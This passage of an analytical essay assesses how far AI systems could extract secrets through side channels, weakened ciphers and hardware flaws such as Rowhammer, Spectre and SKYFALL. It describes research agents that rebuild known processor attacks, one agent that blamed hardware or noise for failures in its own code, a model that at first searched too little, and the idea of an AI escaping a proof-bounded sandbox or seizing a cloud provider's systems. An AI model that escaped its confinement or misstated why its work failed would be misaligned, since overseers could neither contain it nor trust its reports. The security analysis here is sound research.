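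Some reported successes are also mistaken. In *Is it Really Broken?*, Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues (2026) examined a record-setting attack on a public set of recordings from a heavily protected version of AES. They proved that the network had learned nothing from the leak. It had learned to exploit the fact that some of the values it was predicting were more common than others, which was enough to pass the usual tests. A useful check on such a result is whether the network would have scored as well without the recordings.

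Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) complain that researchers have proposed some deep-learning methods without properly analysing their limits or their advantages over older statistical methods. Karayalcin and colleagues add that published results are difficult to reproduce in full. Other networks, however, have clearly learned something real. In *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis*, Karayalcin et al. worked out what some trained networks were doing internally and used this to recover the secret random values that protected the device.

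How much a better network could improve an attack depends on how close that attack already is to the limit. There is room to improve the smart-card attack and attacks on heavily masked devices, but not de Chérisey and colleagues' simulated attack, which already used the best possible analysis.

### Finding something new to measure

An attacker who finds another signal faces a different limit. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could find new signals on an iPhone. Its system, SCAgent, uses a language model to read technical documentation and suggest what an ordinary app could measure. It then rejects suggestions that break the phone's rules or reveal too little. The user has to install the app, but it asks for no special permissions.

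SCAgent made 80 suggestions and kept 39, none of which had appeared in earlier iPhone studies. Among the other 41 suggestions, 30 revealed too little, ten relied on things that iPhone apps can't do, and one was a duplicate. Based on the costs and times in the paper, the search took about an hour of computing and less than two dollars in language model fees.

Using everything it had found, SCAgent correctly identified the open app from 100 candidates 98.1 per cent of the time, and the website being visited from 100 candidates 96.7 per cent of the time. Without the measurements known from earlier iPhone research, it still scored 95.0 per cent for apps and 90.1 per cent for websites. The best earlier attack scored about 94 per cent on both, so blocking every known channel would have left the phone almost as exposed as before. The amount of free disk space alone was enough to identify the app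 93.1 per cent of the time.

SCAgent could also identify what people did inside an app. Using only the new measurements, it distinguished six actions in Flo, a period and pregnancy tracker, with 94.29 per cent accuracy. One of those actions was turning on pregnancy tracking. Xu and colleagues got a test app that could take these measurements through Apple's App Store review, but never released it. They reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026.

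The system only had to choose among apps and websites it had trained on, which is easier than recognising any website. Most of the tests also used old versions of the iPhone's software. On a recent version, accuracy was 96.5 per cent for websites and 82.0 per cent for apps, though the researchers had only four training recordings for each app. Adding a lot of noise to the readings cut website accuracy to about 30 per cent, but would also make the readings less accurate for legitimate apps.

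Here, "new" means that nobody had reported exploiting the measurement on an iPhone, even if researchers already knew the underlying effect from other machines. Xu and colleagues didn't study sound, power use or radio emission, and they recovered no encryption keys. Their results are good evidence that AI can search a documented system for leaks quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it could discover an unknown physical effect.

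### Studying an unfamiliar processor

An attack designed for one processor often fails on another, as TONTOU did on AMD's Zen 4, and manufacturers keep many design details secret. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of AI agents to work out such details by writing small test programs and running them on the chip.

Lyu and colleagues checked ProcReverser's answers on the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor for which they had reliable answers to 16 questions. ProcReverser was right in 81.3 per cent of single attempts, and it answered 15 of the 16 correctly at least once in five attempts. On a simulated processor with hidden settings, it was right in 83.0 per cent of attempts. It also reported conclusions for 23 of 26 questions about the SiFive P550, but the researchers didn't score those for accuracy.

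A single agent using the same language model was right only 17.5 per cent of the time on the C910. The full system divides the work among five agents and checks that each conclusion rests on measurements that could have ruled out the alternatives. In one test without this check, the agents wrongly concluded from a timing difference that the simulated processor was fetching data in advance. With the check, the system detected that a measurement was missing, took it and reached the right answer.

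These agents improved their answers by running new experiments, so they weren't limited to the information in one recording. But they needed to run programs on the processor, and Lyu and colleagues have tested the system only on RISC-V processors, not on Intel, AMD or Arm designs.

Other agents can turn such knowledge into working attacks. In *uGen*, Roy Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) had AI systems rebuild known attacks for particular processors. The success rate reached 100 per cent for one version of Spectre and 80 per cent for a well-known cache attack. One successful program cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes to produce.

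In a separate comparison, a single agent without reference material failed in all ten runs. It often blamed the processor's defences or background noise when its own code was wrong. The full system, with reference material, two agents and specialised measuring tools, succeeded in seven of ten.

uGen finds no new leaks, but it could make old ones more dangerous. If an attack that once took months of expert work now costs a few dollars, the lack of known cases is a poorer guide to the future.

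### Weakening the cipher

An attacker needs less leaked information if the cipher is weaker than people thought. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two July results, both by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that revealed such weaknesses.

One example concerns HAWK, a message-signing method that is a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years when Mythos found, developed and checked an attack in about 60 hours. The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising Mythos wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave practical advice. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

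The other result concerns AES, which scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. Mythos made the best known attack on a weakened, seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack doesn't work on full AES, and even on the weakened version it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, this would take about a million billion years.

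Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent almost a month becoming confident that it was right. At first the model did little searching, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anything to be left to find. This was the same mistake Soberskeptic made, and the model continued making it until a researcher pushed it to keep looking.

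Mythos has also found an attack that breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and runs on an ordinary desktop computer. The full cipher remains safe, but the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed far more computation than any computer could do.

Other models can do some of this work too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July, and six to twelve full-strength schemes. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) called these "still early results" but worth watching. By November an AI had found the quantum attack on structured lattices described at the start, so this ability is advancing quickly.

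Some weaknesses in a cipher help a side-channel attacker more than others. If a weakness only makes testing keys a thousand times faster, it reduces the number of bits the attacker needs from the leak by about 10. A method that completes a key from a fragment, like the one Brumley and Boneh used on RSA, can reduce that number far more. If the cipher is completely broken, as SIKE was, the attacker needs no leak.

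### One device, four kinds of help

In an invented example, a device has a 128-bit key, and its sound gives an attacker one useful measurement, at an SNR of 0.01, each time it uses the key. Recordings of 5,000 uses contain at most about 36 bits of information about the key, which leaves about 92 bits to guess. At a billion guesses a second, trying every remaining possibility would take more than 150 billion years.

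Better reasoning or a better-trained network could help a lot if the attacker had been getting only 10 of those 36 bits. But neither can get more than 36, because analysis can't add information to a recording.

If an AI finds something else to measure, with an SNR of 0.1, the minimum for the whole key is about 1,860 uses, so 5,000 might be plenty. The limit on the sound is still correct, but it no longer protects the key. However, the AI must be able to make the new measurement, which may mean running a program on the device or getting a sensor close to it.

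A flaw in the cipher can also change the outcome. If it made testing the remaining keys 67 million times faster, the same factor as for the smallest version of HAWK, the search would take roughly 2,400 years on one computer, or three months on 10,000. This assumes the attacker can combine the flaw with the leaked information, which isn't true of every flaw.

If someone disputes a calculated limit by saying that the AI would be much smarter, they must mean that it would find a new measurement or a weaker cipher, and they should say which.

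## Allowing for hardware flaws nobody has found

A calculated limit on a leak is only as good as the description of the device behind it.

No designer can reason about every detail of a real chip, which contains billions of slightly different transistors. Designers instead use a model in which a transistor is a switch and a memory cell keeps its bit until a program changes it. The model is accurate enough for building computers, but it leaves out most of the physics. More than once, a physical effect it left out has broken a security argument that was sound within the model.

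### Bits that flip next door

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Using one row also slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program uses a row so often between two refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit, although no program has written to that cell.

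Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first large study, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and flipped bits in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the weakest, using a row 139,000 times was enough to flip a bit, and a program can do that between two refreshes. A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google showed that an ordinary program could use such flips to take control of a whole computer.

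Manufacturers built a defence into the next generation of memory, DDR4. The chip looks for rows in unusually heavy use and refreshes their neighbours early. Many practitioners thought this had solved the problem, but researchers kept finding patterns of use that the defence missed.

| Published | Type of memory | Where researchers flipped bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, Kim and colleagues | DDR3 | 110 of 129 modules |
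| 2020, *TRRespass* | DDR4, with the new defence | 13 of 42 modules |
| 2022, *Blacksmith* | DDR4, with the new defence | 40 of 40 modules |
| 2025, *Phoenix* | DDR5, with a stronger defence | 15 of 15 modules, all from SK Hynix |
| 2025, *GPUHammer* | Graphics memory | An Nvidia A6000 graphics card |

The results from 2020 and 2022 show that a failed test can be weak evidence of safety. Anyone reading the 2020 paper might have thought that about two thirds of DDR4 modules were safe, but in 2022 a more varied search succeeded on every module in a similar collection. The better search probably explains most of the difference, though the two collections weren't identical.

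Newer memory can also be easier to disturb, because the cells are smaller and closer together. In a 2020 study of 1,580 chips, bits in the weakest chips flipped after only about 9,600 uses of nearby rows. So a safety margin measured on one generation of chips may not hold for the next.

### The program that never writes

One hardware question in Yudkowsky's quiz is about a program with a machine-checked proof that it never writes to a certain region of memory. The proof covers all the other software on the computer and the layout of every transistor. The host asks whether a superintelligence running inside that program could write to the forbidden region anyway. Soberskeptic says no, because nobody can violate a valid proof. Oldhand says yes, and the host agrees, citing Rowhammer.

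Soberskeptic is right about proofs. A proof shows that its conclusion follows if its assumptions are true. Rowhammer doesn't change that, but it makes the assumption about how transistors behave false. In a narrow sense the conclusion still holds, since the program never issues an instruction to write to the region. The bits there change while the program is using its own memory.

The proof still rules out every route that depends on an ordinary programming mistake, and those are the routes attackers know best. The remaining routes rely on physical effects, which give the attacker far less control than a software bug would. Rowhammer affects only cells that are weak enough and close enough to memory the program can use, and the attacker can't freely choose what to write. Kim and colleagues flipped no bits in 19 of the modules they tested.

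The host's "yes" is therefore too general. It is correct for a machine with vulnerable memory, if the forbidden region is near memory that the program can use heavily. On any other machine, the superintelligence would need a different physical effect, and the quiz doesn't include one.

A designer can respond by adding the disturbance to the model. If heavy use of one row can flip bits in the next, the designer can leave an empty row between the program and the forbidden region to absorb the damage. This corrected model is better than the original but still wrong for some newer chips. In 2021 Google researchers described an attack called Half-Double, which flipped bits two rows away on those chips.

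seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers list the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware works as specified, so a reader can see what the proof doesn't cover and test it separately.

### Two decades of Spectre

Rowhammer might have been hard to foresee because it depends on the physics of memory cells. Spectre needed no unusual physics, and it still went unnoticed for about twenty years.

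Intel first combined branch prediction and early execution in its mainstream processors with the Pentium Pro in 1995. The programmer's manual for such a processor describes what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, which hold the numbers in use. When the processor discards an instruction it ran early, it undoes those effects but not the trace the instruction left in the cache. The manual didn't treat that trace as part of an instruction's result, so a program could be correct according to the manual and still leak secret data.

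Researchers knew most of the techniques behind the Meltdown attack long before 2018. A 1995 conference paper warned that programs could signal to each other through the timing of an Intel processor's cache, and attacks that stole keys through caches were well established by the 2010s. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh tried to read protected memory through instructions the processor ran early. He failed and published a negative result. Meltdown, which reads protected memory in almost exactly this way, became public within six months.

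Nobody reported Meltdown or Spectre for two decades, and then several groups independently found one or the other within months. Among them were Google's Project Zero and a team that included Paul Kocher, whose timing attack had opened the field in the 1990s. They had most likely all read the same recent work on caches and started asking the same question. Flaws don't turn up at a steady rate, and a new tool or idea can reveal many at once.

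Spectre has also been hard to eliminate. VUSec's Branch Target Reuse, one of the 2026 attacks described earlier, is another variant. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it affects processors from all three companies.

### Assurances that failed

When Spectre became public, some manufacturers said that their chips were safe. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the instructions a processor must understand, which any company may use in its designs. RISC-V International (2018), then called the RISC-V Foundation, said that "no announced RISC-V silicon is susceptible". SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, said its own were unaffected because they never changed the contents of the data cache based on a guess.

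That is a good reason, because a chip that doesn't do this can't leak through Spectre. But it applied to the simple processors of the time. Faster designs guess more, and companies wanted them. By 2019, Gonzalez, Korpan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the attack on an open-source RISC-V design that runs instructions out of order (*Replicating and Mitigating Spectre Attacks on a Open Source RISC-V Microarchitecture*).

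Companies later sold chips of that more ambitious kind. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reports that all the out-of-order RISC-V processors on the market, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's XuanTie C910 and C920, were vulnerable when tested. The fastest published rate for these chips is 338 bytes a second, from an attack that read kernel memory on the C910, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). Reading a 32-byte key at that speed takes about a tenth of a second.

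RISC-V International doesn't appear to have withdrawn the 2018 statement, and by April 2026 it had added an introductory note on its website that the statement "remains accurate today". That may be true if the statement covers only chips announced by January 2018, since the C910 dates from 2019 and the P550 from 2021. But a customer reading it in spring 2026 would naturally have assumed it included the chips then on sale.

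Because people thought commercial RISC-V chips were too simple to attack, Linux and other important software lacked most of the protections that Intel and AMD users had received years earlier. The RISC-V instruction set has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculative execution. Until it does, Lyu and colleagues note, someone has to test each protection on each processor and retest it when the design changes.

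A chip that was safe from Spectre could still be vulnerable to other side channels. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes running a set of cache tests, originally written for Intel chips, on the C910 and two simpler SiFive processors. Of the vulnerabilities tested, 65.9 per cent were present in all three chips and only 6.8 per cent were absent from all three.

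AMD's case is more worrying because its assurance concerned known flaws in its own product. In July 2025 AMD disclosed a group of flaws, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, that let a program infer other programs' data from instruction timing. AMD said that its newest design, Zen 5, was not vulnerable to two of them. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AMD has now corrected this statement. Zen 5 processors are affected, though differently from older ones, and also have a third flaw of the same family.

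Neither AMD nor Google has reported any attack that used these flaws, and Google rates the problem as medium severity. But AMD knew the design, knew which flaws to look for and had good reason to check. An outsider who reasons from a published diagram of the chip should expect to be wrong more often than AMD.

### How SKYFALL got past the earlier fixes

The same week, a team from ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL*, another unexpected attack from the same family. It let them read data inside AMD processors that even the most privileged software isn't supposed to see.

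To save time, an AMD processor guesses which cache slot holds a piece of data. It bases the guess on a short code calculated from the data's address, and different addresses can have the same code. Earlier attacks exploited this for virtual addresses, the ones that programs use. SKYFALL showed that the processor also calculates codes from physical addresses, which identify locations in the memory chips, and from addresses that exist only inside the processor. An attacker could therefore find an address of their own whose code matched that of protected data. The paper describes three attacks that exploit gaps in AMD's earlier fixes.

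One attack recovered data from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. AMD's SEV-SNP technology is meant to protect that data from the cloud company. The others recovered decrypted microcode (the processor's internal instructions) and data from a protected mode used for managing the hardware.

According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. To extract a disk-encryption key, the researchers also altered the test machine so that it paused while the key was exposed, though they say a known technique could achieve the same thing in a real attack. A dishonest cloud company could meet these conditions, as could an AI that had taken over the company's systems, but an ordinary customer renting space on the server could not.

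Another ETH Zurich team broke SEV-SNP that week in a different way. Its attack, Mior, works while the server is starting up, by tampering with the table that records who owns each page of memory. Some of the same researchers had already found two other ways to corrupt that table. Three known ways to corrupt one table are a better reason to expect a fourth than the general idea that all hardware has flaws.

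### Eighteen years in the firmware

Arguments about hardware usually assume that the firmware works. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads, and most manufacturers build theirs from the open-source project EDK II. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic each found the same critical bug in EDK II.

The mistake dates from April 2008. Unlike Rowhammer or Spectre, it is an ordinary software bug, but it undermines the same kind of argument. An attacker who can reach a machine over the network while it is starting up that way can run a program before the operating system loads. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's team used the bug in a laboratory to start a machine with an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was still switched on. The attacker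 has to know the machine's firmware version to do more than crash it.

Many people had a chance to find the bug. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports Anthropic's account that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and automated testing projects had targeted it. In January 2024, researchers who had evidently studied the same networking package closely disclosed nine other bugs in it, but this one remained. The package had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

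Google's system found the bug in May and Anthropic's in early September. Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without a crash to help locate the bug. The maintainers published their warning on 22 October, but computers stay vulnerable until each manufacturer releases new firmware and the owner installs it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months.

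### Putting a number on the unknown

Spectre and the Zen 5 correction are well known because something went wrong, and nobody reports it when a chip goes another year without leaking. These stories therefore can't support a general rule such as "most assurances about hardware fail eventually".

A fair sample would include every statement that manufacturers made in, say, 2016 about what their processors don't leak. Someone could then count how many had been shown to be false ten years later, but no such count seems to exist. If it covered 40 statements and six had been shown to be false, the rate would be 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 29 per cent. That rate would be a minimum, because some of the other 34 statements might be false due to flaws that nobody had found or published.

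The length of the period also matters. If AMD made its statement about Zen 5 when it disclosed the original flaws, the statement would have held up for one year but not for two.

Simple counts of flaws don't help much. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in a single round in November 2026. But the total includes flaws in Intel's software and many bugs in AMD's graphics products. It also doesn't show how much anyone had examined, or how many of the flaws would expose a key.

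#### How long flaws last

The ages of newly found flaws look more informative. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used an AI coding tool to find a bug that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003. Anthropic says that many of the flaws its Mythos model found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27.

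These ages are also a biased sample. A bug that someone fixed within a month in 2005 wasn't there for an AI to find in 2026, so the old bugs that remained were the ones earlier methods had missed. The sample also excludes flaws that nobody has found yet, because they have no recorded age.

The best-known study of lifetimes avoids part of this problem. For their 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained records of more than 200 secret software exploits, which were working attacks on flaws that the manufacturers didn't know about. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after someone found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

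#### How often two people find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that about 5.7 per cent of such flaws become public in a given year because somebody else finds them. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*, also from 2017. They studied more than 4,300 publicly reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and found that at least two people or groups had independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

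If the rate stayed constant at the RAND figure, a flaw known to one group would have a 56 per cent chance of staying unknown to everyone else for ten years. At the other figure, the chance would be only 11 to 20 per cent. Both figures could be right for their own samples. Many people hunt for bugs in popular browsers and are paid for what they report, whereas the RAND exploits came from a group with good reasons to choose flaws that others would miss. Hardware flaws are probably closer to the RAND sample, since fewer people can study a processor and its design is usually secret.

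Overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a chip and another, working independently, finds 20, with six flaws on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 30, or a fifth. If its 20 flaws are also a fifth of all the flaws, the chip has about 100. Together the teams have found 44 different flaws, so about 56 remain.

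This estimate is usually too low. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so both teams find the easy ones and their lists overlap more than they would by chance. Two AI models trained on similar material may also miss the same flaws. The estimate also covers only the kinds of flaw that the teams look for. A careful count in 2010 would have included no Spectre flaws, because nobody was looking for them.

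Two companies found the EDK II bug, but we don't know how many other flaws each found in the same code, or how many of those both found. Without those numbers, nobody can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

#### What AI does to the old figures

Both 2017 studies measured the rate when people did the searching. The EDK II bug went unfound for 18 years and was then found twice in about four months, which suggests that AI has changed the rate, at least for software.

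Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of flaws its models find in other people's software. By 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates from a year of searching. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent. If the rest were confirmed at the same rate, which they may not be, there would be nearly 36,000 real flaws, of all severities. The software's developers had fixed 629 flaws by the same date.

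Those numbers make it hard to believe that ordinary software was running out of undiscovered flaws, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many remain in chips. An AI can read all of a program's source code, but for most processors it has no equivalent and must learn by experiment, which is slower and requires the chip. The systems described earlier that look for new channels on phones or study unfamiliar processors show that AI can do some of this work. Nobody has yet run them on enough hardware to say how much remains to be found.

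Someone who needs a figure anyway should choose a range and say what it refers to. A modern processor almost certainly has at least one undiscovered leak of some kind, given how regularly researchers find them. A specified chip is much less likely to have a leak that exposes its keys to any program running on it, and this risk barely applies to a simple processor that runs only its owner's programs.

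### What the public record leaves out

Published attacks show the minimum that is possible, but someone may know of a better attack and have kept it secret. TEMPEST, the American programme to stop equipment from leaking signals, shows how far secret knowledge can be ahead of published work.

The main source is *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an article the National Security Agency printed in an internal journal in 1972 and declassified in 2007. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted their most sensitive teletype messages with a machine supplied by Bell Telephone. In 1943 an engineer at Bell's laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room jumped every time the machine operated. The engineer could use the jumps to read the message being encrypted.

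The Army was sceptical, so Bell's engineers set up in a building across the street from one of its code rooms in New York, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they handed over about 75 per cent of the text the room had processed.

After the war the government largely forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 and found that it could read messages from about a quarter of a mile along the signal line. The public learned that such attacks were practical in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published a demonstration of reading a computer screen from its radio emissions with modest equipment. An outsider who relied on published demonstrations in 1984 would have been about forty years behind.

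Companies hold back knowledge as well, usually for much shorter periods. Intel applied for patents on defences against Rowhammer in 2012, two years before Kim and colleagues published their study. Google knew about the EDK II bug for five months before the public did. AMD's fixes for Zen 5 were in a public collection of Linux firmware from 23 September, about seven weeks before they made the news. Such delays are often sensible because they give manufacturers time to prepare a fix, but they mean that published attacks lag behind what some companies already know.

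How much to raise the minimum estimate depends on who the claim is about. A criminal gang probably knows little that isn't public, though it may buy an exploit from someone who knows more. A large spy agency may be years ahead of public research in areas it cares about. An AI trained on public text starts from the public record, but it could learn more if it works for an organisation that shares its secrets, or if it breaks into one and steals them.

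Secret knowledge of a flaw doesn't remove the other limits. The government kept the signal's existence secret, but the engineers who picked it up from across the street in New York still needed a machine that leaked, equipment within range, and a recording.

### From "there may be a flaw" to a claim

An undiscovered flaw can add a signal that nobody included in the calculation. For example, the sound of one device reveals at most 36 bits of its 128-bit key over 5,000 uses. If its processor also had a leak like the one in the C910, an attacker who could run a program on it could read the whole key in about a twentieth of a second.

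But for an AI to read this key through an unknown flaw, several things must all be true. The chip must have a flaw, the flaw must expose the part of the machine that handles the key, the attacker must have enough access to use the flaw, and the AI must find it before the key changes. Suppose someone puts the chances of these at 90, 10, 30 and 20 per cent, each assuming the ones before it. The chance of all four is then about half a per cent. Someone else might keep the 90 per cent and put each of the others at 50, which gives about 11 per cent. They agree on how likely the chip is to have a flaw but differ twentyfold on how likely the AI is to get the key. To settle that difference, they would have to discuss the chip and the attacker's access. Pointing out that there may be an unknown flaw wouldn't help, because they already agree on that.

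The possibility of an unknown flaw also isn't evidence for a particular attack, because it supports reading the key through sound just as well as through light or any other channel, however implausible. But three published ways to corrupt the same table in AMD's servers are a reason to distrust that table, and a failed search for flaws by a capable AI with full access to a chip would be a reason to trust the chip somewhat more.

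Some conclusions hold whatever flaws the chip has. No flaw can put a microphone in the room, give an attacker a recording of a signature the device never made, or reveal a key the chip never held. Because of that last limit, the owner of a very valuable key may keep it on a separate device that does nothing else.

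## Reaching a verdict: five claims worked through

Once a claim about a leak is precise, and someone has compared it with published attacks and calculated limits, it can have a grade. Five grades cover most cases:

- Demonstrated under the stated conditions: someone has done it with the same kind of device, access, sensor and time.
- Demonstrated only under easier conditions: someone has done something similar, but with a closer sensor, a weaker device or more help.
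- Within the limits but never demonstrated: no calculation rules it out, but nobody has published a success.
- Excluded by the limits for the stated measurement: the recording can't contain the secret, or the leak can't carry it in the time allowed.
- Too vague to grade: the claim leaves out something that would change the answer, such as the device or the attacker's access.

A grade describes only what is possible, so a claim that an attack happened also needs a probability. The probabilities below are rough judgements that can be replaced if better data is available.

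### A key from any power light

The first claim is that someone can read a key from the power light of a randomly chosen device. The device has to be chosen from those that have a power light and use a secret key. Suppose the attacker has a good camera and can film for an hour.

The published camera attacks recovered keys from a smart card and a phone whose software had known timing flaws. A random device is a harder target, so this claim has been demonstrated only under easier conditions.

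For a rough probability, suppose that one device in four has a light that reveals when a calculation starts and stops. Jancar and colleagues found the Minerva flaw in about one in twelve of the smart cards they tested. Suppose also that one device in three uses its key often enough, and that the attacker can get the signatures or send the messages the attack needs. Multiplying the three fractions gives about 0.7 per cent, or one device in 144. The one-in-four and one-in-three figures are guesses, and smart cards may not be typical of other devices.

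Oldhand's ten per cent in the quiz is about fourteen times higher, but Oldhand was talking about a superintelligence, which might find unpublished timing flaws. That could justify a higher figure, though the camera experiments don't show how much higher.

### Files that someone has written over

Many people believe that a good laboratory can recover a file from a hard disk after someone has overwritten it. The belief goes back largely to Gutmann's 1996 paper *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, which described ways to recover erased data and to prevent its recovery.

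A hard disk stores bits as tiny magnetised patches, and writing a new bit doesn't quite remove the old one. If a normal 1 has a strength of 1.00, a 1 written over a 0 might come out at 0.95, and a 1 written over another 1 at 1.05. The drive reads both as 1. Someone who knew the new data and had a much more sensitive instrument could in principle work out the old data from the difference.

Gutmann proposed 35 overwrites, with patterns for every common type of drive. No single drive needed all of them, but people ran the full set anyway. In a later note, Gutmann complained that they treated it as "a kind of voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits". Gutmann recommended a few passes of random data for a modern drive.

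The economist Daniel Feenberg looked up Gutmann's references and wrote a reply, NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?*. Two of the references had pictures of overwritten bits, one showing six bits and the other eight, and neither picture was completely readable. None of the references Feenberg could find described anyone reading overwritten files. He also cites an estimate that scanning one platter of a disk with a suitable microscope would take more than a year.

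Feenberg also points to the 18-minute gap in one of President Nixon's Watergate tapes. The tape stored information about a million times less densely than the disks of Feenberg's day, and many people want to know what was erased, but nobody has recovered a single speech sound from the gap.

*Overwriting Hard Drive Data*, a 2008 paper by Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar, measured how often an overwritten bit could be recovered correctly. Wright summarised it on the blog of SANS, a security training organisation. The rate was 92 per cent on a pristine drive and 56 per cent on a drive that had been in ordinary use, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At 56 per cent, the chance of getting all eight bits of a letter right is just under 1 per cent.

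If the errors are random and independent, a superintelligence could not use its knowledge of language to fill the gaps. A reading that is right 56 per cent of the time provides only about 0.01 bits of information about each stored bit, or 0.08 bits per letter. English text contains roughly one bit of information per letter, even for a reader who uses context as well as possible. The readings therefore contain less than a tenth of the information needed to reconstruct an unknown document.

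The readings could still confirm a guess about what a file contained, even if they are useless for reading it. Suppose an investigator already has a 1,000-letter document and wants to know whether it was once at a particular place on the disk. The readings should match about 4,480 of its 8,000 bits if it was there, and about 4,000 if it wasn't. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

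The word "overwritten" is also used loosely. Feenberg found many companies offering to recover "overwritten files", but all except one meant files whose directory entries were gone but whose data remained. An operating system may also leave copies of a file elsewhere on the disk. Blancco, which sells erasure software, reports that over 30 per cent of enterprises had a data leak in the previous year, and that a third of those leaks came from reused equipment that still held data, which can be read without a microscope.

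A precise version of the claim is that a laboratory can recover an unknown text from a modern hard disk after someone has overwritten every sector once with random data. This is excluded for the instrument used in the 2008 measurement on a used drive. If the claim covers any possible instrument, the better grade is "within the limits but never demonstrated", because nobody has calculated what the best possible instrument could read.

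Gutmann did not entirely rule this out either. His later note, quoted on Forensic Focus, says that recovery from recent drives is unlikely "except perhaps a single level", meaning data overwritten only once. But bits have become smaller since then, and thirty years have passed without a publicly known success. A probability below 1 per cent seems fair.

Official advice has moved in the same direction. In 2014 NIST said that one overwrite of a magnetic disk typically hinders recovery even with state-of-the-art laboratory methods. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) has since replaced that guideline, and it refers readers to outside standards for most technical details.

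### badBIOS

*Meet "badBIOS," the mysterious Mac and PC malware that jumps airgaps* (Goodin, October 2013) reported that three years earlier, the security consultant Dragos Ruiu's MacBook Air had updated its own firmware and then would not start from a CD. Ruiu came to suspect malware that could infect the firmware of Windows, Mac, Linux and BSD computers and spread on USB sticks.

Infected machines also seemed to communicate without any network connection, apparently by playing sounds too high for people to hear. That would be a covert channel, with malware at both ends. Boing Boing's *badBIOS* quotes Ruiu's best evidence, which is that the data packets stopped when he removed one machine's speaker and microphone.

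Most parts of the claim were believable. Malwarebytes' *badBIOS* (2013) compared the malware to Flame, a spying program that could send signals by Bluetooth, and mentioned research on ultrasonic networks. In November 2013 Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz published an experiment in which laptops exchanged about 20 bits a second by near-ultrasound over almost 20 metres. Ruiu was also a credible witness, since he organised the CanSecWest and PacSec security conferences (McRee, *Happy Halloween*, 2013).

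But nobody else confirmed that the malware existed. Ruiu released data from the affected machines, and people who examined it found nothing abnormal. Suppose someone had given the story a 20 per cent chance beforehand, and thought real malware would have had an 80 per cent chance of showing up in that data. Finding nothing should then lower their estimate to about 5 per cent. Thirteen years without a confirmed sample should lower it further, perhaps to 1 or 2 per cent.

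The test with the speaker is hard to weigh because, as Malwarebytes pointed out, nobody had reviewed how Ruiu did the analysis. A machine that is already misbehaving can stop sending packets for many reasons. A recording of the ultrasound would have been much better evidence, because others could have checked it for data.

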